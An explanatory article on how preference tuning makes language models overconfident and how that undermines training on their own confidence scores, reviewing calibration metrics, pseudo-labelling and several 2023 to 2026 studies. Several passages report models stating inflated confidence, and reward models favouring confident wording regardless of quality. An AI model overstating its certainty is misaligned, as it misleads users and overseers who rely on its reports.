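# Using a model's own confidence to weight its training after preference tuning

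## What model confidence is and how training uses it

Language models can supply part of their own training data. In the simplest arrangement, a developer gives a model a large set of questions without an answer key and collects an answer to each, along with the model's confidence, a number for how likely the answer is to be right. The developer discards every answer whose confidence falls below a cut-off, such as 90%, and trains the model on the rest. This saves the expense of checking the answers, but it works well only if the confidence is accurate. If six in ten of the retained answers are right, rather than nine in ten, the model learns many of its own mistakes.

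Most models used in this way have gone through preference tuning, a stage of training that makes responses more appealing to people but usually also makes the model overconfident. A confidence cut-off that was safe for filtering the original model's responses may let in far more errors from the tuned model. Besides filtering, other methods weight each example by its confidence, reward the model for confident responses, or treat its most common answer as correct. Overconfidence makes some of these methods fail and barely affects others, depending on how each one uses the confidence score.

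Developers rarely publish measurements of a model's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue that synthetic data generation and data filtering both rely on confidence that researchers seldom check. They reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration. They present the review as an illustration, not a full survey, but anyone who wants to filter data with one of these models has to measure its calibration first.

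### Base models and tuned models

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not tuned further. In pretraining, the model reads a very large body of text and predicts each next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, note the standard result that this penalty is lowest, in expectation, only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. So pretraining directly pushes the model's probabilities towards the true ones, at least for tokens.

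Instruction tuning, which is supervised training on example responses to instructions, usually comes next. Preference tuning then moves the model towards responses that people, or a stand-in for them, prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards responses with a high predicted reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Neither objective ties the probability of an answer to its chance of being true.

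A tuned model has gone through instruction tuning, preference tuning or both, and it is often hard to tell which stage changed what. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares six pairs of models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, each pair consisting of a base model and its released "instruct" version. Such comparisons measure the combined effect of all the training after the base model, so a loss of calibration may not come from preference tuning alone.

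### Three sources of confidence

Token probabilities come straight out of the model. The model gives each token a probability that depends on the question and on the tokens already written. Multiplying these numbers, $p_1$ to $p_T$ for an answer of $T$ tokens, gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$P(\text{answer}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T$$

A model's probability for an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.36. Long answers get tiny products whatever their quality, so researchers often take the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens, to make lengths comparable. Here that gives 0.71. On a multiple-choice question, the answer is a single letter, and its probability can serve as the confidence. In free text, the probability is spread over all the wordings of the same answer.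 *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked to name the capital of France, which may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. A low probability for any one of these may reflect uncertainty about the phrasing rather than the city.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true, and measured the probability the model gave to "True", which they call P(True). Other methods ignore which token was chosen and measure how concentrated the whole probability distribution is at each step. One of these, self-certainty, averages $-\log p$ over the $K$ most probable tokens, and is high when one token has nearly all the probability. With four tokens, a split of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 scores 3.46, while an even split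 scores 1.39. A certainty reward is a training reward computed from such a measure, averaged over the response. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, found that these measures also reflect features of the text that have little to do with truth. Digits, mathematical symbols and formatting score higher than ordinary words, and the later pieces of a word score higher than its first piece, probably because the beginning of a word makes the rest easy to predict.

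The second source is agreement between samples. The developer has the model answer the same question many times with some randomness, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and counts the answers in each group. If 40 of 50 samples mean "Paris", that answer has a vote share of 0.8. Nakkiran and colleagues use another language model to reduce each response to a short answer before counting, and use the largest group's vote share as the confidence.

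The third source is verbalised confidence, where the model writes a figure such as "90%" or a phrase such as "fairly confident". It can be read from the text of the response alone. According to a taxonomy in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), verbalised confidence and token probabilities each take about one generation, agreement takes one generation per sample, and token probabilities require access to the model's internals that a text-only interface does not give.

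These measures need not match. Token probability reflects wording as well as content. Agreement measures how stable an answer is, so it can be high when a model has a fixed misconception. A stated percentage is itself generated text, and may partly imitate the way people talk about being sure. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested five small, now old Qwen2.5 models on factual questions and mathematics. Stated confidence was nearly uncorrelated with sample agreement and with a probe that read the model's internal activations; the pooled rank correlation was 0.086.

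The models' stated confidence was also inconsistent with their choices. They gave a confidence of 90 or above in 13,121 of 15,000 numerical statements. Ghosh and colleagues let them choose between answering, for one point if right and minus two if wrong, and passing for zero. Answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds, yet the models passed in 26.8% of the cases where they had stated 90 or above.

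Larger comparisons haven't settled which measure of confidence is best either. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) reports that, across 20 models, how well a model separated right from wrong answers when choosing to keep or withdraw them had no correlation with how well it did so when stating its confidence on a different benchmark. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies that disagree on whether stated or token confidence is better, and shows that the ranking can change with how researchers measure it, even on identical answers. In experiments by Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, models were on average 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer, depending on the method of asking, when the prompt presented it as their own than when it presented it as the user's. When a model labels its own data, the prompt presents the answers as the model's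 own unless the developer rearranges it.

### Measuring the level and the ranking

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. In the definition that Guo and colleagues use, a perfectly calibrated model satisfies

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

so that of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, about 80 are right. Three measures recur in the literature, and ten imaginary answers are enough to show how they work. Suppose a model gives five answers a confidence of 0.9, and four of them are right. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.6, and two of them are right.

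Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

In the example the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, each bin holds half the answers, and ECE is 0.15.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

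$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

Under the Brier score, a right answer given with 0.9 confidence scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81, where lower is better. The ten answers average 0.225. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability.

AUROC measures ranking: it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The example has six right answers and four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs and ties in 10, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71, compared with an expected 0.5 for random confidence scores.

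Now change only the confidences and leave the answers alone:

| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 (as above) | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.369 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the model's confidence is far too high, but it still ranks the more accurate group above the less accurate one. A developer who knows the true accuracies can correct the level by mapping 0.99 to 0.8 and 0.95 to 0.4. The model in the last row is perfectly calibrated because it assigns its overall accuracy to every answer, but this means it doesn't rank the answers at all, and no remapping of its confidence can recover which ones were good. A method that needs to choose between answers can't use this model's confidence, however low its ECE.

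The Brier score responds to both faults and can be split into parts that measure them separately. It equals reliability (the squared calibration gaps) minus resolution (how far the groups' accuracies spread around the average) plus a term for the difficulty of the task. For the first row, that is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225. Ghosh and colleagues made the same split on 842 real questions. Stated confidence had about half the calibration error of sample agreement (0.037 against 0.070), but also half the resolution and a worse Brier score. It looked well calibrated because it stayed close to the average accuracy, so choosing a confidence signal for training by ECE alone would have meant picking the weaker one.

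A confidence score can be used to rank responses across different questions or responses to the same question, and it can do the first well while failing at the second. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the first question are right, and all ten have a score of 1. One response to the second is right, and all ten have a score of 0. AUROC is 0.9 when the twenty responses are pooled but 0.5 within each question, where all the scores are the same. Zhou and colleagues also tested five reasoning models with four certainty measures on three sets of mathematics and science questions. For every pairing of model and measure, certainty was better at telling easy questions from hard ones than at telling right from wrong responses to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, discrimination within a question was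 close to chance on all four measures.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, found the same gap when they used nine instruction-tuned models' confidence to weight votes among sampled answers. The best-calibrated signal, a 0-or-1 self-rating, helped least. P(True) had six times the calibration error (0.030 against 0.005, after rescaling) but helped most, because it more often gave the right response a higher score than the wrong one when both answered the same question.

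### What each use requires

| Use in training | What it requires | What it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Filter across questions | Ranking across questions, and a threshold that fits the level | Inflated confidence, if the developer moves the threshold |
| Weight on each example | The level itself | Small errors of level |
| Reward normalised within one question (GRPO) | Differences between responses to that question that favour right ones | Any constant shift in level |
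| Majority vote | The commonest answer is right | A vote share that is too high or too low |

A filter with a threshold of 0.9 keeps five of the ten answers in the first version, one of them wrong. In the overconfident version it keeps all ten, four of them wrong, and raising the threshold to 0.97 restores the original selection. This is easy to do once a developer notices the problem, but they can't tell that the old threshold no longer works without some questions whose answers are known.

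Overconfidence does more harm when confidence is used as a weight, because there is no threshold to adjust. If each answer counts in proportion to its confidence, the wrong answers carry 33% of the total weight under the calibrated numbers (0.8 and 0.4) and just under 40% under the inflated ones (0.99 and 0.95), compared with 40% under no weighting. Overconfidence therefore removes almost all of the method's effect, even though the ranking is intact.

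GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning for language models, samples several responses to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and, in its usual form, divides by the group's standard deviation. When certainty is the reward, scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 therefore produce the same training signal as 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55, and a uniform rise in confidence after tuning does no harm. But when the responses hardly differ in certainty, the division scales trivial differences up to the size of large ones. Using certainty as a reward also depends on ranking responses within a question, the weaker of the two kinds of ranking, so a certainty reward for a model like GPT-OSS-20B would contain very little correct information.

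A majority vote doesn't need a confidence score. It uses the model's most common answer as a pseudo-label, which training treats as correct. Taubenfeld and colleagues give an example with two possible answers, where a model that is right 60% of the time needs 40 samples for its majority to be right 90% of the time. By the same arithmetic, if the model is right only 40% of the time on a question, the majority of 40 samples is wrong about 90% of the time, and more samples make the error more likely. Weighting votes by confidence may not help, even when the right answer gets the highest confidence. Zhou and colleagues describe five responses, four of which share a wrong answer. Even if the one right response has twice the certainty of each of the others, the wrong answer wins the weighted vote by four to two.

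The majority answer can be wrong even when most samples agree on it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, an older generation, on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. On the science questions, the full-size GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1 mini's answers agreed with each other less but were about as accurate. Ding notes that preference tuning could produce this pattern by concentrating probability on one answer, but the data do not identify the cause.

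### Pseudo-labels before language models

Training a model on its own confident predictions is an old idea, and researchers knew its main danger before anyone applied it to chatbots. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2024) traces its use in deep learning for images to *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013). Lee trained a network on a few labelled handwritten digits and many unlabelled ones, and at every update treated the most probable class of each unlabelled image as its true label. With 600 labelled images, the error rate fell from 8.57% to 5.03%. Lee also showed that the method in effect minimises entropy, the spread of the model's probabilities over the classes. It moves probability towards the answers the model already favours, which later papers call sharpening, so confidence rises whether or not those answers are right.

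When a network trains on its own wrong predictions, it becomes more confident in them and harder to correct. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) call this confirmation bias in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, plain pseudo-labelling with 4,000 labelled images had an error rate of 11.40%. Adding mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels and so keeps confidence down, cut the error to 7.16%. With only 500 labelled images, mixup alone still left an error of 32.10%, and Arazo and colleagues also had to guarantee a minimum number of labelled images in every training batch.

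To filter out wrong pseudo-labels, *FixMatch* (2020), an influential pseudo-labeling method, keeps only those whose confidence is above a threshold. Rizve, Duarte and colleagues (2021) argue in *In Defense of Pseudo-Labeling* that poorly calibrated networks also give wrong predictions enough confidence to pass. They added a second test, running the network ten times with random parts switched off and keeping a label only if its probability barely changed. *Do not trust what you trust* (2024) found that leading pseudo-label methods were still significantly miscalibrated.

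Training a model on its own labels is riskier when the data changes over time. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes how DroidEvolver, a malware detector that updated itself this way, suddenly collapsed in later tests with realistic proportions of harmless and malicious software. ADAPT's own detector uses mixup to improve calibration and keeps the original human-labelled examples in every monthly retraining. Lee's method and FixMatch also train on true labels alongside the pseudo-labels. Language models that train on majority answers or certainty rewards often do so without any true labels.

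## What preference tuning does to confidence

In its 2023 GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI published an early measurement showing that calibration got worse after RLHF. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that later model releases did not continue to include such measurements. Most of the evidence since then comes from researchers who work with open-weight models, because they can download both the base model and the tuned version. These researchers agree that released tuned models tend to be more overconfident than their base models. They disagree about which stage of tuning is responsible and whether tuning also damages ranking. Damage to ranking would be worse for anyone who trains on confidence, since no rescaling can repair it.

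### Multiple-choice questions and the chat format

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested their six pairs of models on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They took the probability of each answer letter as the model's confidence in that option, and scored all four options rather than only the one the model chose. They ran each tuned model twice, once with the same plain prompt as the base model and once in the chat format, in which special markers separate the user's turn from the assistant's. This separates the effect of the changed weights from that of the format.

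| ECE on MMLU | Base model | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

ECE rose in every pair, from an average of 0.06 to 0.22. The changed weights account for 0.13 of the rise and the chat format for 0.03. Accuracy rose by almost five percentage points in the same comparison, even as the models' probabilities became less accurate. ECE rose only slightly for Llama 3.1 70B but almost sevenfold for Gemma 3 4B.

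These figures mostly describe the level of confidence. The average Brier score also worsened, from 0.15 to 0.23, but that score depends on both level and ranking, and the comparison doesn't include AUROC.

The chat format also affects models that judge their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were more confident in answers that the prompt presented as their own. The researchers had placed each of the four options in the assistant's turn, including the three wrong ones, so the extra confidence went even to answers the model would not have chosen. Only one option can be right, so confidence in the four should add up to 100%. Depending on the method of asking, the average total was 198% to 315% in the assistant's turn and 135% to 243% in the user's turn. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias and was 8 to 22 percentage points more confident in answers in the assistant's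 turn.

A developer can reduce this effect without retraining by pasting the model's answer into the user's turn before asking how likely it is to be right. On MMLU, this lowered ECE by an average of 0.10 for P(True) and 0.26 for confidence stated in words. It is less clear that the method helps a developer choose between answers, because when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues plotted right and wrong answers separately, the two groups overlapped heavily.

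### Confident errors in free-text answers

A data filter uses only the answers above its confidence threshold, so the number of mistakes at the top of the scale matters more than the average error. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted these mistakes for five base models and their tuned versions, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 22,267 short factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They measured confidence as the length-adjusted probability of the answer, and counted any wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.95 as a confident error. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

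| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Wrong share above 0.95, base | Wrong share above 0.95, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

Preference tuning multiplied the number of confident errors by 10 to 35. That increase overstates the harm to a confidence filter, because the number of confident correct answers also grew, by a factor of two to four in most models. The share of confident answers that are wrong is more informative. If a developer kept every answer with confidence above 0.95, 3% to 4% of the kept answers would be wrong for the base models and 11% to 26% for the tuned ones.

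The exact sizes of these changes are doubtful because the tables in *The Alignment Paradox* contradict one another. A breakdown by question set lists 92 confident errors for Qwen3 8B before tuning and 924 after, instead of 50 and 1,768. In that breakdown, the share of answers with confidence above 0.95 that are wrong rises from at most 1.3% to between 6% and 15%. The tables also conflict on whether the tuned models were more or less accurate than the base models. Tuning makes the filter much worse on either set of numbers, but the "35 times" figure is unreliable.

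Huang and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the weights from that of the chat format. They concluded that the weights account for most of the increase, but their counts don't support this. Mistral 7B made 63 confident errors as a base model, 864 as a tuned model with a plain prompt and 1,630 in the chat format, so the weights account for about half of the rise. They account for about a third for Qwen3 8B and about 15% for Llama 3 8B. This comparison is rough, because the base models' prompt contained two worked examples and the tuned models' plain prompt contained none. On MMLU, by contrast, the chat format accounted for only about a sixth of the rise in ECE. Free-text answers may be more sensitive to the format than single-letter answers.

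The study's most worrying result is that agreement between samples barely separates right answers from wrong ones after tuning. Huang and colleagues had the models answer again ten times with some randomness, and 68.4% of the tuned models' confident errors were rigid, meaning that repeated samples gave the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's samples spread over different meanings, distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned models, which is almost chance. If this holds generally, a developer can't fix the problem by changing the agreement threshold, because a tuned model's samples agree about as much when it is wrong as when it is right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also cite a study by Nakkiran and colleagues, which measures confidence as the share of samples with the same meaning, as one in which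 post-training damages calibration.

Other confidence signals remain more reliable after preference tuning. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, measured confidence in five tuned models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 families on seven benchmarks. On tasks with a fixed list of answers, they divided the probability of the chosen label by the total for all permitted labels. On open questions, they used a method close to P(True), asking the model whether its answer was correct and dividing the probability of "Yes" by the total for "Yes" and "No".

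The models were badly calibrated, with average ECE between 0.11 and 0.26, but their average AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.81. On TriviaQA, one of the two datasets that Huang and colleagues used, self-evaluation had an AUROC of at least 0.75 for all five models. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a tuned model's token probabilities can still rank answers fairly well when its samples are no longer informative.

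Confidence scores that rank answers well are still awkward to use if nearly all of them are close to 0 or 1, and Xie and colleagues found this pattern in the tuned models. They had Qwen3 4B look up documents for any TriviaQA question on which its confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%. After supervised training that improved calibration, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. A developer who raises a filter's threshold to compensate for overconfidence could have the same problem, because most thresholds would select nearly the same answers and the useful ones would be very close to 1.

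### Which stage does the damage

Comparing a base model with its released chat version shows only the combined effect of all the tuning stages. To separate the stages, researchers need either a model whose developer published each intermediate version or the means to run the training themselves.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, trained models themselves and attributed the loss of calibration to instruction tuning. They started from LLaMA 7B, an early open-weight model from Meta, and measured ECE on next-token prediction, on names in Wikipedia text and on MMLU. Calibration suffered most after three passes through Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and responses written by an OpenAI model. The same amount of data from OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote, did less harm. On MMLU, the first pass through it improved calibration,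 but later passes worsened it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca does more harm because its examples resemble one another.

They then ran RLHF on the model tuned with Alpaca and found no significant further loss of calibration. This is weak evidence that RLHF is harmless. To save computing power, they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Their own instruction-tuning experiments had shown that LoRA protects calibration, with ECE often moving by only about 0.001 between passes. LoRA may therefore have prevented damage that full training would have caused. The evidence is also weak because the model was already badly calibrated before RLHF.

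Huang and colleagues used Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with a published checkpoint after each stage of tuning. The stages are, in order, instruction tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that pass an automatic correctness check. The researchers asked each checkpoint the same 22,267 questions.

| Tülu 3 checkpoint | Confident errors | Wrong share above 0.95 | Entropy of the first token |
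|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% | 3.6 |
| After instruction tuning | 258 | 8% | 2.8 |
| After DPO | 621 | 12% | 2.2 |
| After RLVR | 852 | 13% | 1.9 |

Every stage adds confident errors. Instruction tuning increases them by the largest factor, four, while DPO adds the largest number. Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability when it begins an answer, also falls at every stage. Answers stayed at about three tokens throughout, so a change in length doesn't explain the result. RLVR, in the last row, rewards correctness rather than what people like, but confident errors still rose by 37%, which suggests that human preferences are only part of the problem.

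A second series of checkpoints, from Mistral 7B to the chat model Zephyr, is harder to interpret. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after instruction tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. But the instruction-tuned model wrote full sentences of around ten tokens, and ordinary variation in wording pulled its average probability below 0.95. First-token entropy, which length doesn't affect, fell from 3.1 to 2.0 and then to 0.7. Here too, both instruction tuning and DPO made the model put more probability on one answer.

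In the most direct comparison of training methods, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B in three ways on the same data, for 1,600 steps each, and averaged the results over their seven benchmarks.

| Version of Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised training | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

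Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. Compared with the starting model, however, both methods lowered ECE, and GRPO did not change AUROC. Only DPO lost some ranking ability, and the effect varied by task. Its AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629 on grade-school mathematics but rose from 0.809 to 0.850 on a sentence-completion task. ECE fell partly because the answers improved. With GRPO, accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points and ECE fell by 2.8, so confidence itself barely changed. So GRPO and DPO left most of the overconfidence in place, while supervised training removed it.

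The experiment is also weak evidence of how preference tuning affects a base model. Qwen3 4B had already gone through reinforcement learning, so some of its starting ECE of 0.163 may come from that training. For DPO, the rejected answers were random wrong labels or empty strings, rather than responses that people had disliked. Xie and colleagues also trained the supervised version to judge its own answers on the same seven tasks they used to test it.

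Zhu and colleagues found that supervised training harms calibration, while Xie and colleagues found that it restores calibration, probably because the training data differed. Supervised training pulls a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training examples. When the examples are verdicts on the model's own answers, those frequencies reflect how often it is right. When the examples are fluent responses from another model, they reflect how that model writes, and a small model can learn to write confidently about things it doesn't know.

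### Reward models that favour confident wording

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) investigated the reward model as a possible cause of overconfidence. It compared the confidence that models stated, on a scale from 0 to 10, before and after preference tuning, using Llama 3 8B with RLHF and Tülu 2 7B with DPO. The RLHF used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose. The stated scores covered a fairly wide range before preference tuning and clustered at the top of the scale afterwards.

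To test whether reward models encourage this, Leng and colleagues took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test set that labels the better response in each pair. They added a line with a random confidence score to each response, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When they gave a reward model two copies of the same response, it consistently scored the high-confidence copy above the low-confidence one, whether the response was good or bad. When the worse response had high confidence and the better one had low confidence, the reward model scored the worse response higher much more often than before. A DPO-trained model, whose probabilities can serve as a reward model, had the same bias.

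The bias is clear, but its effect in ordinary training is less clear. Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO and tested them on six datasets, with direct answers and with step-by-step reasoning. They report that plain PPO worsened calibration, but for Llama 3 8B their table shows a lower ECE, which means better calibration, after PPO in nine of the twelve comparisons. For Mistral 7B with direct answers, ECE rose on five of the six datasets, but by less than 0.02.

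Accuracy again explains much of the discrepancy. On grade-school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, PPO raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 55% to 74%, while ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, or about 0.985 before PPO and 0.996 after. The instruction-tuned model's stated confidence was already near the maximum, so PPO could hardly raise it. AUROC was 0.51 before and 0.52 after, so the stated scores barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones at either point.

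A control experiment gives better evidence that the reward model matters. Leng and colleagues added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts and kept the ordinary reward model, so the reward could depend directly on the stated scores. For Llama 3 8B, ECE was higher than with plain PPO in nine of twelve comparisons, and AUROC was lower in nine. On science questions with step-by-step reasoning, AUROC dropped from 0.68 to 0.55. Rewarding the model for sounding sure thus inflated its stated confidence and made it less useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

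They proposed two repairs, neither of which needs an answer key. PPO-M retrains the reward model on responses with artificial confidence scores. Write $R(y, h)$ for the reward of response $y$ with high confidence and $R(y, l)$ for the same response with low confidence. With $y_c$ as the preferred response and $y_r$ as the rejected one, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(R(y_c, h) - R(y_c, l)\bigr) - \log \sigma\bigl(R(y_r, l) - R(y_r, h)\bigr)$$

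where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss is low when the reward model favours high confidence on preferred responses and low confidence on rejected ones.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward. It deletes the confidence statement from a response, obtains a score $\hat r$ for what remains, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of recent scores. With $s$ as the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the reward is

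$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

When a response scores one point above the average, a stated confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward and one of 0.1 subtracts 0.8. When it scores one point below, the signs reverse. The bonus is linear in the stated confidence $s$, so the model does best by stating either 1 or 0, a fault that proper scoring rules avoid.

Both repairs lowered the level of confidence. These are the results for Llama 3 8B with direct answers:

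| Method | ECE, CommonsenseQA | AUROC, CommonsenseQA | ECE, SciQ | AUROC, SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| PPO-M | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| PPO-C | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.59 |

Accuracy and conversational quality stayed about the same. On MT-Bench, a test of chat responses, plain PPO scored 8.00, PPO-M 8.05 and PPO-C 7.87. On these two datasets, the repairs did not improve how well stated confidence ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, and on SciQ they made it worse. Results on other datasets were mixed. For a developer selecting training data by stated confidence, the repairs would bring average stated confidence closer to actual accuracy but would help little in telling which answers are right.

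Adding the PPO-M loss to DPO worked better. On grade-school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, it lowered the ECE of Mistral 7B from 0.42 to 0.19 and raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.72. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data gave an ECE of 0.35 and an AUROC of 0.60. All these methods use the preferred response as a stand-in for the correct one, so they carry over the errors made by the people or models that ranked the responses.

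### How maximising reward concentrates probability

Overconfidence can also arise when the reward model is unbiased. Suppose that on some type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B the other 40%, and the model can't tell the cases apart. A calibrated model gives A a probability of 0.6. If it samples its answers from those probabilities, it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, whereas a model that always answers A is right 60% of the time. A reward for correct answers therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is still wrong 40% of the time.

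RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and this limits the effect without removing it. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the original model's probability for response $y$ and $r(y)$ is its average reward. In the example, A and B have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4. With $\beta = 0.05$, the ratio between their probabilities grows from 1.5 to about 82, and A ends up with a probability of almost 0.99. A weaker penalty, meaning a smaller $\beta$, would push it closer still to 1.

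This arithmetic also suggests why some confidence signals might hold up better than others after tuning. Suppose A is right 95% of the time on another type of question. After training, the probability of A is even closer to 1 than in the 60% case, so the token probabilities still rank the two types correctly. But sampling hardly distinguishes them, because even at a probability of 0.99, ten samples all agree about nine times out of ten. This would fit the near-chance AUROC that Huang and colleagues found for semantic entropy and the better figures that Xie and colleagues found for self-evaluation, although neither study tested the explanation.

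DPO has no separate reward model, but it creates a similar pressure. Its loss depends on the margin $\Delta$, which is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The slope of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

which gets smaller as the margin grows but never reaches zero. So DPO always has some reason to widen the gap, including on pairs where the model has no knowledge of which response is true.

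Huang and colleagues kept running DPO on an already tuned Mistral 7B. Confident errors rose from 1,630 after one pass through the data to 2,409 after eight, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. They then put a ceiling on the margin, setting it lower where the original model had been less certain. After eight passes, that version made 1,559 confident errors and kept its accuracy. In a single pass, the ceiling removed only 2.4% of the errors. ECE still rose with the ceiling in place, from 0.28 after one pass to 0.36 after ten. So unlimited margins explain some of the overconfidence from prolonged DPO, but less of what a short run produces.

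Xiao and colleagues (2025) call the extreme case "preference collapse", in which a model ignores every alternative to the favoured answer. They repair it with further fine-tuning. For milder cases, Kadavath and colleagues found that adjusting only the temperature, which controls how spread out the probabilities are, largely restored an RLHF model's calibration.

### Does it help to ask the model?

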